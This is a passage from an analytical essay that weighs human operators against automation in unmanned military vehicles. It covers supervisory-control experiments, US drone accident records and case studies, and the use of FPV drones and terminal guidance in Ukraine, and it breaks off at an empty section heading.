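The experiment gives some support to the first part of Taylor's argument, that operators adapt to constraints in a system's design. The planner's short-sightedness was such a constraint, and operators worked around it. However, the designers knew about the problem and had given operators a menu for marking new search areas. Operators only had to notice when to use it, which is easier than inventing a solution. Messages from a simulated command centre also changed the priority of some targets, a small change of orders,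 but the results do not show separately how well operators handled these changes.

The experiment did not test recovery from failures. No engine failed, no sensor gave false readings, and the vehicles could not be destroyed. The planner also had no way to represent doubt about whether a vehicle was working properly or could finish a task. The nine operators improved a mission in which everything worked. The earlier test for keeping the operator left out this benefit because it assumed that automation completes every routine mission. Better routine results might therefore be a good reason to keep operators, even if they rarely rescue anything, but this reason is separate from their adaptability.

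### How often to involve the operator

In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, frequent prompts to redirect the planner led to worse performance and a heavier workload. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then let 29 people choose how often they were prompted, using a dial that set the time between prompts anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turned them off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, in which the dial started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

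Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when the dial started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds. They could have quickly changed a bad setting, but 12 of the 29 never touched the dial in the session that started at 30 seconds. Across all sessions, operators used the dial 62 per cent of the time and tended to stay close to the starting setting.

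This result counts against the claim that operators adapt to the limits of a design. The designers' starting value affected how well the mission went, even though operators could change it by turning a dial. They may not have realised that the prompts were hurting their performance. On average, operators looked at new plans about equally often whatever the starting value, so more frequent replanning alone does not explain why they did worse. They may have done worse because each prompt takes some attention even if the operator ignores it.

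The dial helped operators regulate their own work but did not improve performance overall. When the researchers had fixed the interval, shorter intervals made operators busier, but with the dial their workload was similar in all three sessions.

In the other experiment from 2012, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators influence the planner more directly. Designers normally fix the weight of each objective beforehand, but these operators could change the weights during the mission. One version let them choose a single objective, and another let them combine several with equal weights. People who could combine objectives had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they rated their own performance and confidence highest, but their missions did not go significantly better. The extra awareness might still have been valuable in an emergency, when someone has to work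 out quickly what has changed.

An older study they describe, by Forest and colleagues, shows why such benefits can be hard to measure. Six people planned drone missions with instructions to destroy valuable targets in as little time as possible. The plans that scored best on target value and time came from the version of the software that did not let people change the objectives. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered other factors, such as the risk to the aircraft, so the lower-scoring plans may have been sensible ones that the score undervalued, or they may simply have been worse. Human judgement is supposed to be useful partly because it takes in factors that designers left out, so an experiment that scores only the designers' factors will miss some of its value.

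### Help that switches on when attention slips

An operator has to notice a change before adapting to it. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested whether operators noticed changes during simulated five-minute missions with one drone and one ground vehicle. Participants identified targets in the drone's pictures, dealt with obstacles in the ground vehicle's path, and answered radio calls. Occasionally an icon on the map moved, and they had to press the space bar if they noticed.

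In a first experiment with 16 young adults, participants noticed only 35 per cent of the moves that happened while they were working with the drone. When the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment, they noticed 13 per cent. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts on operators to spot surprises, because a vehicle that needs help draws attention away from other changes.

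A second experiment, with another 16 people, added software that took over identifying the drone's targets. In one version, the software always switched on halfway through the mission. In the adaptive version, it switched on then only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes so far.

| Second half of the mission | No software | Always switched on | Switched on if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
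| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 for the whole mission | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Taking one task away from participants roughly doubled how often they noticed a change. In the meta-analysis by Wickens and others, more automation tended to go with lower situation awareness, but these participants had too much to do, and the software gave them time to look at the map. They did not handle the ground vehicle any better, however.

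The advantage of the adaptive version is hard to explain. Nearly everyone missed enough changes to trigger the software, so it switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. Participants therefore got almost exactly the same help, at the same moment, as in the version that always switched on. The software's response to individual needs can't easily explain the large gap between 42.9 and 57.8 per cent. These results support using some automation much more strongly than they support making it adaptive.

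These participants also only had to notice a change, not decide what to do about it, and the researchers did not test what happened when the software identified a target wrongly. Rovira and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in an experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe. Participants in a simulated battle chose which friendly unit should engage the most dangerous enemy. When software recommended the right choice, they decided faster and more accurately. When it recommended the wrong one, their accuracy dropped sharply, and the drop was larger with software that was right 80 per cent of the time than with software that was right 60 per cent of the time. Software that only laid out the relevant information did not cause such a drop.

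Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend a high level of automation for collecting and analysing information, and a moderate level for decisions unless the software is completely reliable. The software would show which roads the trucks could have reached by now, and the operator would pick one. This advice is sensible when the operator has time to think. But people do not always follow recommendations blindly. The nine collaborators in Cummings's experiment received complete schedules and still changed almost a third of them.

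### Outdoor flights and a swarm of a hundred

*Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) describes outdoor tests in which three quadrotors and a fixed-wing drone supported a resupply mission. The tests used the same auction method as Cummings's simulation, and an operator entered and changed tasks without steering individual aircraft. The team completed the mission in 13 of 14 trials.

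The system coped with failures common in field tests, but the engineers gave most of the credit to health-monitoring tools built into the design. This supports automation more than operators, at least for faults that engineers expect. The trials also showed a problem that the simulation had not stressed, which the engineers called churning: outdoor uncertainty sometimes made the planner keep revising its task assignments and routes. A person might be good at stopping this by telling the aircraft to stick to a plan, but the 13 successes don't show how many missions the aircraft would have completed unsupervised.

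DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested supervision on a much larger scale. In its final field experiment, at Fort Campbell in 2021, one commander supervised a swarm of more than 100 air and ground vehicles in a mock town. The commander selected prepared plays and could adjust them slightly, while software directed the individual vehicles. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

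The trial is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but weaker evidence that the person adapts well, because a tolerable workload does not show that the commander's changes improved the result. In a one-hour mission with 100 vehicles, a commander who did nothing else could give each vehicle 36 seconds. Software therefore has to handle most problems with individual vehicles, while the operator adapts the mission as a whole. A few minutes of overload could also matter a great deal if they came just when the mission needed a new plan.

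All of these experiments used planners that are weak by the standards of 2026. The planner from 2012, unlike a general-purpose AI model, could not read a message about the trucks. The newer robot trials do not show how well operators would work with stronger planners. For instance, the 2026 test with a simulated humanoid scored each model working alone, so it cannot show whether a person redirecting the model would have improved its results.

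### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would compare a modern adaptive planner working alone with the same planner supervised by a trained military operator. Both would need the same information. If headquarters tells only the operator that the trucks have turned west, the operator will do better, but sending that message to the planner might have worked just as well.

The faults would have to come without warning, after hours of quiet work that makes attention drift. A separate team should invent them and keep them secret from both the operators and the planner's engineers. They could include a sensor that gives plausible but false readings, an enemy who has learned how the aircraft usually behaves, or an order that makes the original mission pointless. In some missions, the link should fail at the same time as the other fault. Each operator should face only one surprise,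 because someone who has just dealt with one will be watching for the next.

Researchers could first run the planner alone thousands of times in simulation to measure how often it recovers from faults. If it recovers from half of them, a test with only about 47 operators would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 70 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance. Finding 47 qualified crews who are available for a day would probably be harder than building the simulator. Experienced commanders should also judge the results without knowing which missions had an operator, since a fixed score might miss the considerations that make human judgement useful.

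The operator's own mistakes would be harder to measure, because they are rare. By the same calculation as for adaptive controllers, researchers would need to watch about 600 routine missions without losing a vehicle to operator error to show that the rate of such losses is below one in 200. No laboratory is likely to do this with professional crews on full shifts. But air forces already fly far more routine missions than that, and they investigate the ones that end in a crash.

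## What accident records show

American forces have investigated hundreds of accidents with unmanned aircraft since the 1990s. Their reports show roughly how often operators wreck an aircraft but contain far less about how often operators save one, so they can't show whether operators have lost more aircraft than automation would have.

### What counts as a serious accident

The US military calls accidents mishaps and grades them mainly by cost. In the earlier studies, a Class A mishap was one that killed someone or did more than $1 million of damage. By 2017 the Air Force had raised the amount to $2 million, according to *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018). Cheap aircraft can therefore crash often without affecting the Class A figures. The Shadow, a small Army reconnaissance drone, cost $325,000 (*Human Factors in U.S. Military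 Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, 2006). Army Times counted 271 Shadow mishaps, but only one was Class A, a mid-air collision with a transport plane.

Two boards usually investigate a Class A mishap. One looks for causes that could affect the rest of the fleet, and the other publishes a report with its president's opinion of the cause. Until 2006, Air Force analysts coded the human factors afterwards by choosing from more than 360 items, such as "checklist error", and weighting each from 0 (present but not a factor) to 4 (a cause). Many later studies use the HFACS scheme, which covers supervision and the organisation as well as the crew's acts, so an accident can count as having a human cause even if the crew did nothing wrong in flight.

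The same accident can also get different labels. In December 1999 a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance drone, landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California and stopped. It then sped up, left the runway and ended up with its nose in the sand. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reported a software glitch, while Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reported that the aircraft had received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots.

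*Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the programme, attributes the accident to mission planning. The aircraft had returned early because of a temperature problem, and heavy air traffic then forced it to use a backup landing plan. Nobody had checked that plan's taxi commands, which made the aircraft accelerate and turn right as if it had just taken off. Each mission took weeks or months to plan, and the staff were working on at least five at a time.

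These descriptions are compatible. People made the mistake before take-off, and the software carried it out exactly, which is a good example of brittleness. The accident would have happened even with no operator during the flight, so it is not a reason to remove the operator.

### How often investigators blame people

Adams (2005) describes an Air Force study of 221 mishaps across the American services from 1994 to 2003, each with more than $20,000 of damage. Human factors were present in 133 (60.2 per cent). *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) examines all 30 Class A mishaps of the Air Force's Predator up to the end of fiscal 2006. Human error was a cause in 80 per cent of the 15 most recent.

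The table adds three studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann describe and more recent Army figures from Koch (2021) in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. The Reaper, or MQ-9, is the Predator's larger successor, and the Gray Eagle is a related Army aircraft.

| Mishaps studied | Period | Share with a human cause or factor |
|---|---|---|
| 221, all services | 1994–2003 | 60.2% |
| 15 Predator, Class A | 1999–2003 | 67% |
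| 95 Predator, including near misses | 1997–2005 | 50.5% (crew only) |
| 15 Predator, Class A | 2004–2006 | 80% |
| 52 Predator and Reaper, Class A | 2004–2012 | 42% |
| Shadow | 2019–2021 | 40% |
| Gray Eagle, Classes A to C | Five years to 2021 | 41% |

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed only 17 per cent of mishaps to human error in 2004. The figures probably vary largely because studies count differently. Whether human factors were present is a much looser test than whether the operator caused the mishap. In the study of 52 mishaps by Giese and two colleagues, operator error was the main cause in only about a quarter.

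That study also overlaps with the one that found 80 per cent. If both classified causes the same way, people caused only about a quarter of the mishaps from 2007 to 2012, which would be a remarkable improvement in a few years. It is at least as likely that the two studies classified causes differently.

Koch writes that equipment failures still cause most of the Army's drone mishaps. But human error accounted for 40 per cent of mishaps with the Shadow drone in fiscal 2019 to 2021, up from 17 per cent in the previous three years. Shadow crews also flew less, about 30,700 hours in 2021 compared with 77,286 in 2017. Lack of practice could explain part of the increase in human error, although Koch places more emphasis on poor supervision and neglected checklists.

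Human error can account for a growing share of accidents even when operators are not getting worse. The first 15 Predator mishaps happened at a rate of 23 per 100,000 flying hours. Safety analysts blamed operators for six of them, or about 9 per 100,000 hours. The next 15 happened at a rate of just under 11, and analysts blamed operators for 12, which again gives about 9. Operators were making serious errors as often as before, while the equipment had become much more reliable.

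This fits the earlier test for keeping the operator, in which better engineering reduces emergencies but may not change the operator's error rate. I would not rely on it heavily, because there were only 15 mishaps in each period. The Predator force was also growing fast and taking in less experienced people. Nullmeyer and colleagues estimate that at least half of the new sensor operators, who run the cameras, came straight from basic training.

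### Remote crews and crews on board

Most aircraft crash more often when they are new, so it was unfair to compare new drones with manned aircraft that had flown for decades, as early writers often did. Jaussi and Hoffmann instead compared the Reaper with six manned aircraft at the same stages of service. The table gives some of their results in Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours since each aircraft entered service.

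| Total hours flown | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

Only the difference from the F-16 was statistically significant. The test was unusual because each running total includes the mishaps in earlier totals. Jaussi and Hoffmann offer the test more as a description than as proof.

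The result gives mild support to the premise that operators keep their ability to adapt when they move to a console. If distance ruined that ability, the Reaper should have crashed far more often. But Reapers often circle for hours, while fighters maneuver more violently. The F-16, F-15 and A-10 also reached a million hours in the mid-1980s, with older technology. The F-22, which reached 100,000 hours about a year after the Reaper did, had a lower accident rate. Every aircraft in the comparison also had a pilot, either aboard or at a console, so the comparison can't show how a Reaper would perform without one.

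### Errors that begin with the console

Many operator errors start with a badly designed control station. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that problems with the equipment interface caused or strongly contributed to almost half of the later Predator mishaps. In the earlier period, such problems helped cause four of the six mishaps blamed on operators. Adams describes a Predator station that relied heavily on keys whose function depended on which window was open. The study of 221 mishaps also found that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators with no flying experience. This suggests that cockpit skill does not help much at such a console.

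In 2006 a Predator B (also called the Reaper) crashed in Arizona after the displays failed and one operator tried to hand control to another. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, identifies many underlying errors that the official accident report did not address. If a better console would have prevented an error, it makes sense to fix the console before deciding to remove the operator.

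Adams also mentions a NASA finding that playing the aircraft's sound in the control station "proved invaluable" and may have saved some aircraft. Draper and colleagues had expected sound to help but had no results to support this. Even tentative reports of saved aircraft are rare in this literature because accident investigators seldom have a reason to write about aircraft that survived.

### The landing dispute of 2009

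In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for landing its Predators by hand. The Army already let software land its drones, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Young blamed this difference for the Air Force's much higher losses. According to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, the Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps. Human error accounted for 36 per cent of the losses, and about 15 per cent of the accidents happened during landing.

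Landing a Predator by hand was difficult. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, whose wing handled take-offs and landings at Kandahar in Afghanistan, compared the view to looking through a soda straw. After a long mission, the aircraft had burned most of its fuel and was light enough for a crosswind to blow it about easily. Pilots also had no better runway nearby. Nullmeyer and colleagues report that crews sometimes bounced the aircraft, or continued a poor approach when they should have climbed away and tried again.

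The Army's system uses a ground radar to track a transponder on the aircraft. Software compares the aircraft's position with the correct descent path and sends commands for speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushes the aircraft outside set limits, the software breaks off the landing and sends the aircraft around for another attempt. It applies the same limits every time, whereas a tired pilot may decide to continue anyway. Cummings wanted to give machines this kind of measurable, well-understood task.

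Even a perfect automatic landing system would have prevented only about 10 of the 65 losses, or 15 per cent. Young expected a 25 per cent cut from automatic landing and better ground stations combined. A Pentagon spokesman later said that problems with the ground station caused many of the human-error accidents.

The spokesman also said that the Pentagon had no comparable data on the Army's drones, so the comparison between the services is only suggestive. An executive at the Shadow's manufacturer told Route Fifty that the system had handled more than 100,000 missions with very few landing incidents. But the manufacturer had an interest in saying so, and Army Times lists later accidents in which the arresting net failed to catch a Shadow. The Air Force's own bounced landings are stronger evidence for automatic landing than the claim that the Army did better.

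The Gray Eagle, which also lands automatically, later had accidents with many other causes. Army Times counted 54 mishaps from 2011 to 2017, 35 of them Class A. At least 11 of the 35 involved engine problems and seven involved lost links. Four involved uncommanded movements, three aircraft hit mountains, and two ran out of fuel while circling.

Major General Frank Tate, an Army aviation official, said that equipment failures were especially troublesome in drones because nobody on board can take the stick and land softly. His point supports putting a pilot in the aircraft. A remote operator might help with a failing engine if the link works, but seven accidents, a fifth of the Class A total, involved lost links that cut the operator off for at least part of the emergency.

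Operators can also make mistakes before they lose contact that stop the aircraft's fallback from working. Koch describes a crew that loaded the lost-link settings incorrectly and failed to point an antenna at the ground station. The aircraft ran out of fuel and came down. Flying without an operator would not prevent the settings mistake as long as people still enter the settings.

### What automation alone would have done

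Individual accidents can sometimes show whether an aircraft would have survived without its operator, which percentages can't. Jaussi and Hoffmann, drawing on the investigation report, describe a crew that took over a Reaper flying at 8,500 feet over Nevada in June 2016. The crew did not realise that the autopilot's minimum height was set to 9,000 feet, and when they switched the autopilot on, the aircraft began to climb.

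The Reaper's pilot thought something had gone wrong and took manual control with a command meant for landing, which also turned off the automatic protection against stalling. The pilot then reduced power, went back to the handover checklist and missed the stall warnings. The sensor operator noticed the stall and said so, but the pilot did not follow the recovery procedure, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground. Under automation alone, it would almost certainly have climbed 500 feet and carried on. The pilot responded to a surprise, which is the ability the adaptability argument relies on, but misunderstood what was happening.

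In August 2010, a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. FlightGlobal reports that it should have flown back to base by itself but went the wrong way. The Register (2010) quotes Navy officers who said it travelled 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington because of a "software logic flaw". According to AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV*, commanders considered shooting it down or letting it run out of fuel. About 20 minutes after it strayed, the operators regained control from another ground station and landed it at a nearby airfield.

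Automation alone might well have lost this helicopter or caused worse harm over a populated area. Changing stations may have been standard procedure, so the case is better evidence that operators are useful than that they improvise well. Saving the helicopter also depended on regaining the link. In September 2009 the Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan and had to shoot it down after its failsafe did not engage. In 2011 a controller lost every link to a Global Hawk variant over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that the controller followed the correct procedure but could not regain contact. The aircraft flew on until normal turbulence sent it out of control at 51,000 feet.

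Sometimes a working crew cannot help either. In June 2017, a faulty navigation unit on another Global Hawk sent false data that made the aircraft roll left, according to *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018). It dived and broke up in the air. One crew was operating it and another was monitoring from a second station, but neither saved it. A pilot on board might have noticed the roll by seeing the horizon tilt.

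An operator can also have the right idea but lack the training to carry it out. Global Hawks follow waypoints that planners enter weeks before a flight, with a few alternatives that the pilot can select. In a report on a later mishap, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, investigators noted that landing at an airfield not in the plan would require a manual landing, which pilots do not learn.

A crew can make a good decision and still lose the aircraft. In March 2013 a weather technician advised a Predator crew in North Dakota to move their aircraft out of an area of Afghanistan before a storm arrived. A base there then asked for support because it expected an imminent attack, and the crew and the technician agreed to keep the aircraft in place for up to 30 more minutes. Lightning probably struck it on the way out, and it crashed. The investigators found no human factors to blame. Jaussi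 and Hoffmann wonder whether the crew took the risk partly because they were in no danger themselves. Even so, staying may have been the right choice, since protecting soldiers can matter more than saving a drone. The mishap statistics include the loss of the Predator but not any help it gave the base.

Accident records also leave out what operators add when nothing crashes. The RAND history describes how the Air Force squadron testing the Global Hawk learned to "trick" it into photographing targets that were not in its mission plan. The designers had meant the aircraft to fly its planned mission with almost no intervention. Redirecting its sensors in flight was not part of the original concept, but it proved very valuable to the people who used the pictures. This is one of the best real examples of operators adapting to both a design constraint and a changed mission.

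### Rescues that nobody counts

The Fire Scout landed safely, so it does not belong in the Class A figures, and the press probably covered it only because it was heading for Washington. If a crew restores a link over an empty desert, there may be no public record of it. Investigators therefore have many records of operator errors but very few of rescues to compare them with.

Airline safety investigators also study crashes closely and mostly ignore the flights that land safely. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this with a problem from the Second World War. Military planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in other places had not come back, so those places needed the armour. The planners had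 the opposite gap in their data, because they could examine only the aircraft that returned.

Holbrook and colleagues cite an industry working group's finding that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of airline flights. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), by the pilots' union ALPA, uses the same percentage to estimate how often pilots help. ALPA counted about 629,000 successful jet flights for each accident between 2007 and 2016, and 20 per cent of those is about 126,000. If human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, pilots intervene about 157,000 times for every accident to which their errors contribute.

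The union has an obvious interest in this figure. Many malfunctions would not have caused a crash, and designers could automate the response to others. But even if only one intervention in 157,000 prevented an accident that would have happened under automation, pilots would prevent as many accidents as they cause.

No comparable count seems to exist for military drones. The closest is a database that contains 41 Predator near misses and 54 mishaps, which Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) used in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*. They were looking for recurring patterns of error, not measuring how often crews recovered.

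Predator crews' errors led to about 9 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, and the fleet flew almost 60,000 hours in 2006, which makes about five mishaps that year. To offset them, crews had to prevent about five mishaps that automation alone would not have. If an average flight lasted 15 hours and, as on airliners, one in five had a malfunction that needed the crew, crews dealt with about 800 malfunctions in 2006. They would have offset their errors if one in 160 of those malfunctions would have caused a Class A mishap without them. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show that operators could plausibly prevent more mishaps than they cause, even with the error rates in the accident studies.

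Better data would not be very hard to collect. Holbrook and colleagues found that pilots and air traffic controllers seldom report successful adjustments because they see them as a normal part of the job, so NASA recommended using trained observers, crew reports and closer analysis of flight recordings. Drone crews already send their commands electronically, so an air force could log every time an operator overrides the automation, then replay the situation in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the override. The replays would also show when a pilot had mistaken a harmless climb for a fault.

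Such a log would still cover only part of the argument if air forces kept it the way they keep their mishap figures. The Air Force Safety Center leaves out Class A losses caused by direct enemy action, so its statistics contain little about enemy fire on drones. Yet supporters of human control expect people to be most useful against an enemy.

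## Operators and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine face an enemy working every day to make them fail, a condition missing from the American accident records. Each army uses thousands of small attack drones a day, according to *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an analysis in the Small Wars Journal. Most of these drones have had a human pilot, so the war is by far the largest test of how remote operators cope with hostile conditions. The evidence is messy because nobody flies the same missions without pilots for comparison, and many of the figures come from companies that sell drone equipment.

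### What a drone crew does

The most common of these weapons is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a quadcopter 7 to 12 inches across that carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and usually destroys itself on its target. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) describes Jajcay's six months as a volunteer with an FPV team in the Donbas. The pilot sits up to 10 kilometres from the target and wears goggles that show the drone's camera view. The drone has no navigation aids, such as a compass or a satellite receiver, to keep its cost down. The pilot steers by knowing the terrain, while a navigator watches the same picture, along with video from reconnaissance drones, and gives directions aloud. In good conditions, a strike takes about 15 minutes from request to impact.

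These drones began as racing and aerobatic toys, and they can't really hover or fly slowly. The pilot therefore spends most of the flight in the innermost control loop, keeping the aircraft stable. Cummings and colleagues had warned that this leaves little attention for anything else. The navigator takes over some of the outer loops.

Many missions failed before take-off. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter, and the crew could repair only some of them. Wind, rain, snow and fog stopped flights. Few of the drones had cameras that worked in the dark, which lasts 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter. As many as a dozen teams shared a few radio frequencies, and a crew sometimes waited half an hour for a free one.

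Jajcay also counted how the sorties ended. The last row of the table is 100 minus the sum of his other figures, assuming they don't overlap.

| How the sortie ended | Per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the right target and exploded | 43 |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | About 10 |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31 |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down without warning | About 3 |
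| Another drone's signal interfered | At least 3 |
| Anything else, including flying errors and dead batteries | About 10 |

When jamming and interference did not affect the link, the drone reached its target on about 53 of 63 sorties, or 84 per cent. This is a respectable record for remote pilots, but it slightly overstates their skill, because most of the targets had already been hit by another weapon and were presumably easier to find and less likely to move. Jajcay does not give the number of sorties. If there were 200, chance alone could have shifted the 43 per cent by about seven points in either direction.

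The success rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. The team must therefore have declined between three and five requests in ten. Refusing a hopeless flight is a good use of judgement, and commanders who overruled the crew sometimes sent drones into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly running. But the crew made this judgement before launch, so it did not involve adapting a flight already under way.

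Other estimates are lower or vaguer. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPVs usually succeeded in only 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots usually managed 30 to 50 per cent. The Small Wars Journal analysis puts effectiveness at 20 to 50 per cent, based on fragmentary Ukrainian data that vary widely between units. It also cites figures from Ukrainian special operators showing that it takes 10 to 15 FPVs to disable a heavily protected armoured vehicle. Such a vehicle can survive several hits, so the share of drones that hit may be higher than one in 10 or 15.

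### What the pilot can change in the air

Radio signals weaken as a drone descends, because hills, trees and buildings come between it and the pilot. Jajcay's team worked around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting momentum carry it in after the picture failed. This can hit a parked tank, but if the picture fails two seconds before impact, a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour will have gone 20 metres by the time the drone arrives. The method is also too imprecise to hit a doorway or a basement entrance.

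A pilot can also sometimes get past a jammer. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, interviewed a Ukrainian drone trainer about the contest over frequencies, in which operators exploit momentary gaps in the jamming. A guidance system called VGI-9, which CSIS describes, displays the signal-to-noise ratio. When the ratio falls towards zero, the pilot levels the drone and switches on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot notices the jamming and chooses the response, but relies on a function that an engineer designed in anticipation of the problem.

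Operators of ground robots offer a clearer example of improvisation. In a situation report from August 2026, Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, describes a remotely operated Ukrainian supply robot that moved out of the path of an attacking FPV drone and then continued its delivery. Earlier footage showed other robots making similar escapes. In these cases, operators at a console adapted to an intelligent enemy during a mission. But the evidence comes from published videos, and armies have little reason to publish footage of robots that failed to escape.

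A pilot has the fewest options when the enemy jams the link. Jajcay writes that FPV operations became "effectively impossible" once jammers were available and switched on. In the earlier test for keeping the operator, such a jammer brings *a*, the chance that the link works when needed, close to zero, so the operator's ability to improvise makes no difference.

### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack without its link to the pilot. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a terminal guidance module that consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target such as a truck, and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck on the screen. One algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the truck's outline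 as it moves.

The simplest way to steer from such a picture is to watch for drift. If the truck grows larger but stays on the same bearing, the drone is going to hit it. If the truck slides to the right, the drone has to turn right until the sliding stops. The software can make these corrections many times a second, without waiting for a signal to travel to the pilot and back. CSIS puts that delay at two to three seconds in some cases, during which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres.

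Much of onboard guidance's advantage against jamming comes from the distance at which it locks on. Portable Russian jammers typically protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds to cross 300 metres, and a pilot would have no control during that time. Software that locks on from a kilometre away, the average in combat according to CSIS, starts its approach before the drone enters the circle.

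The guidance copes with gusts and with a target that swerves, much as the learned flight controllers did in trials, but it stays on the chosen target. If the pilot realises, just as the picture breaks up, that the target is a burnt-out truck with a working one parked behind it, the drone will still hit the burnt-out one. A VGI-9 pilot can nudge the drone towards a thinner part of a tank's armour while the link lasts. After the link drops, the drone will probably still hit the tank, but not necessarily where it does the most damage.

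### How much guidance improves the hit rate

Several of the most impressive claims for terminal guidance come from The Fourth Law, a company that sells it. Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) repeats one of them. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (August 2026), a summary of reporting by the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, includes another from the company's Maksym Savanevskyi.

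| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 10–20% to 70–80% | People in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, interviewed by CSIS |
| A drone becomes four times likelier to hit | The Fourth Law, about its TFL-1 module, in Defense One |
| A radio-controlled drone becomes two to four times as effective | Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, in Euromaidan Press |

A success rate can quadruple only if it starts at 25 per cent or less, so Jajcay's team, at 43 per cent, could not have achieved a fourfold gain. If every sortie had reached its target and the same share of charges had failed to explode, about 81 per cent would have succeeded, slightly less than double. The 70 to 80 per cent in the CSIS interviews is close to that maximum. Either the newer drones also had better fuses and parts, or the interviewees were counting something more generous, such as hits per lock-on.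 The interviewees were also satisfied if a drone struck within a "reasonable" radius of its aim point.

None of these sources describes a trial in which similar crews flew against similar targets with and without the module, so the claimed multiple is uncertain. But the module could save armed forces money even if it improved success rates far less than the makers promise. A sortie cost Jajcay's team about $500 in materiel. Adding a $100 module would lower the cost of each hit as long as the success rate rose from 43 to about 52 per cent.

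Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, 10,000 of them with such software. Bondar estimated that the military wanted the software in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported that by July 2026 terminal guidance had "largely solved" the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. The guidance spread through short-range FPVs in 2025 and then to longer-range drones, which began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys in the spring of 2026.

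Axe's broad point is plausible, but "largely solved" overstates the evidence. Burke (2026) met Ukrainian soldiers and officials and reports in *August in Ukraine* that darkness, bad weather and jamming can still limit FPVs. Onboard guidance protects the last stretch of a flight, but the pilot usually still needs a link to reach the area and choose a target. Accounts have also differed on whether guided drones can hit moving vehicles. Makers told CSIS that their systems could strike vehicles moving at 64 or 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The convoy attacks of 2026 suggest that this limit has since eased.

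### Changes between flights

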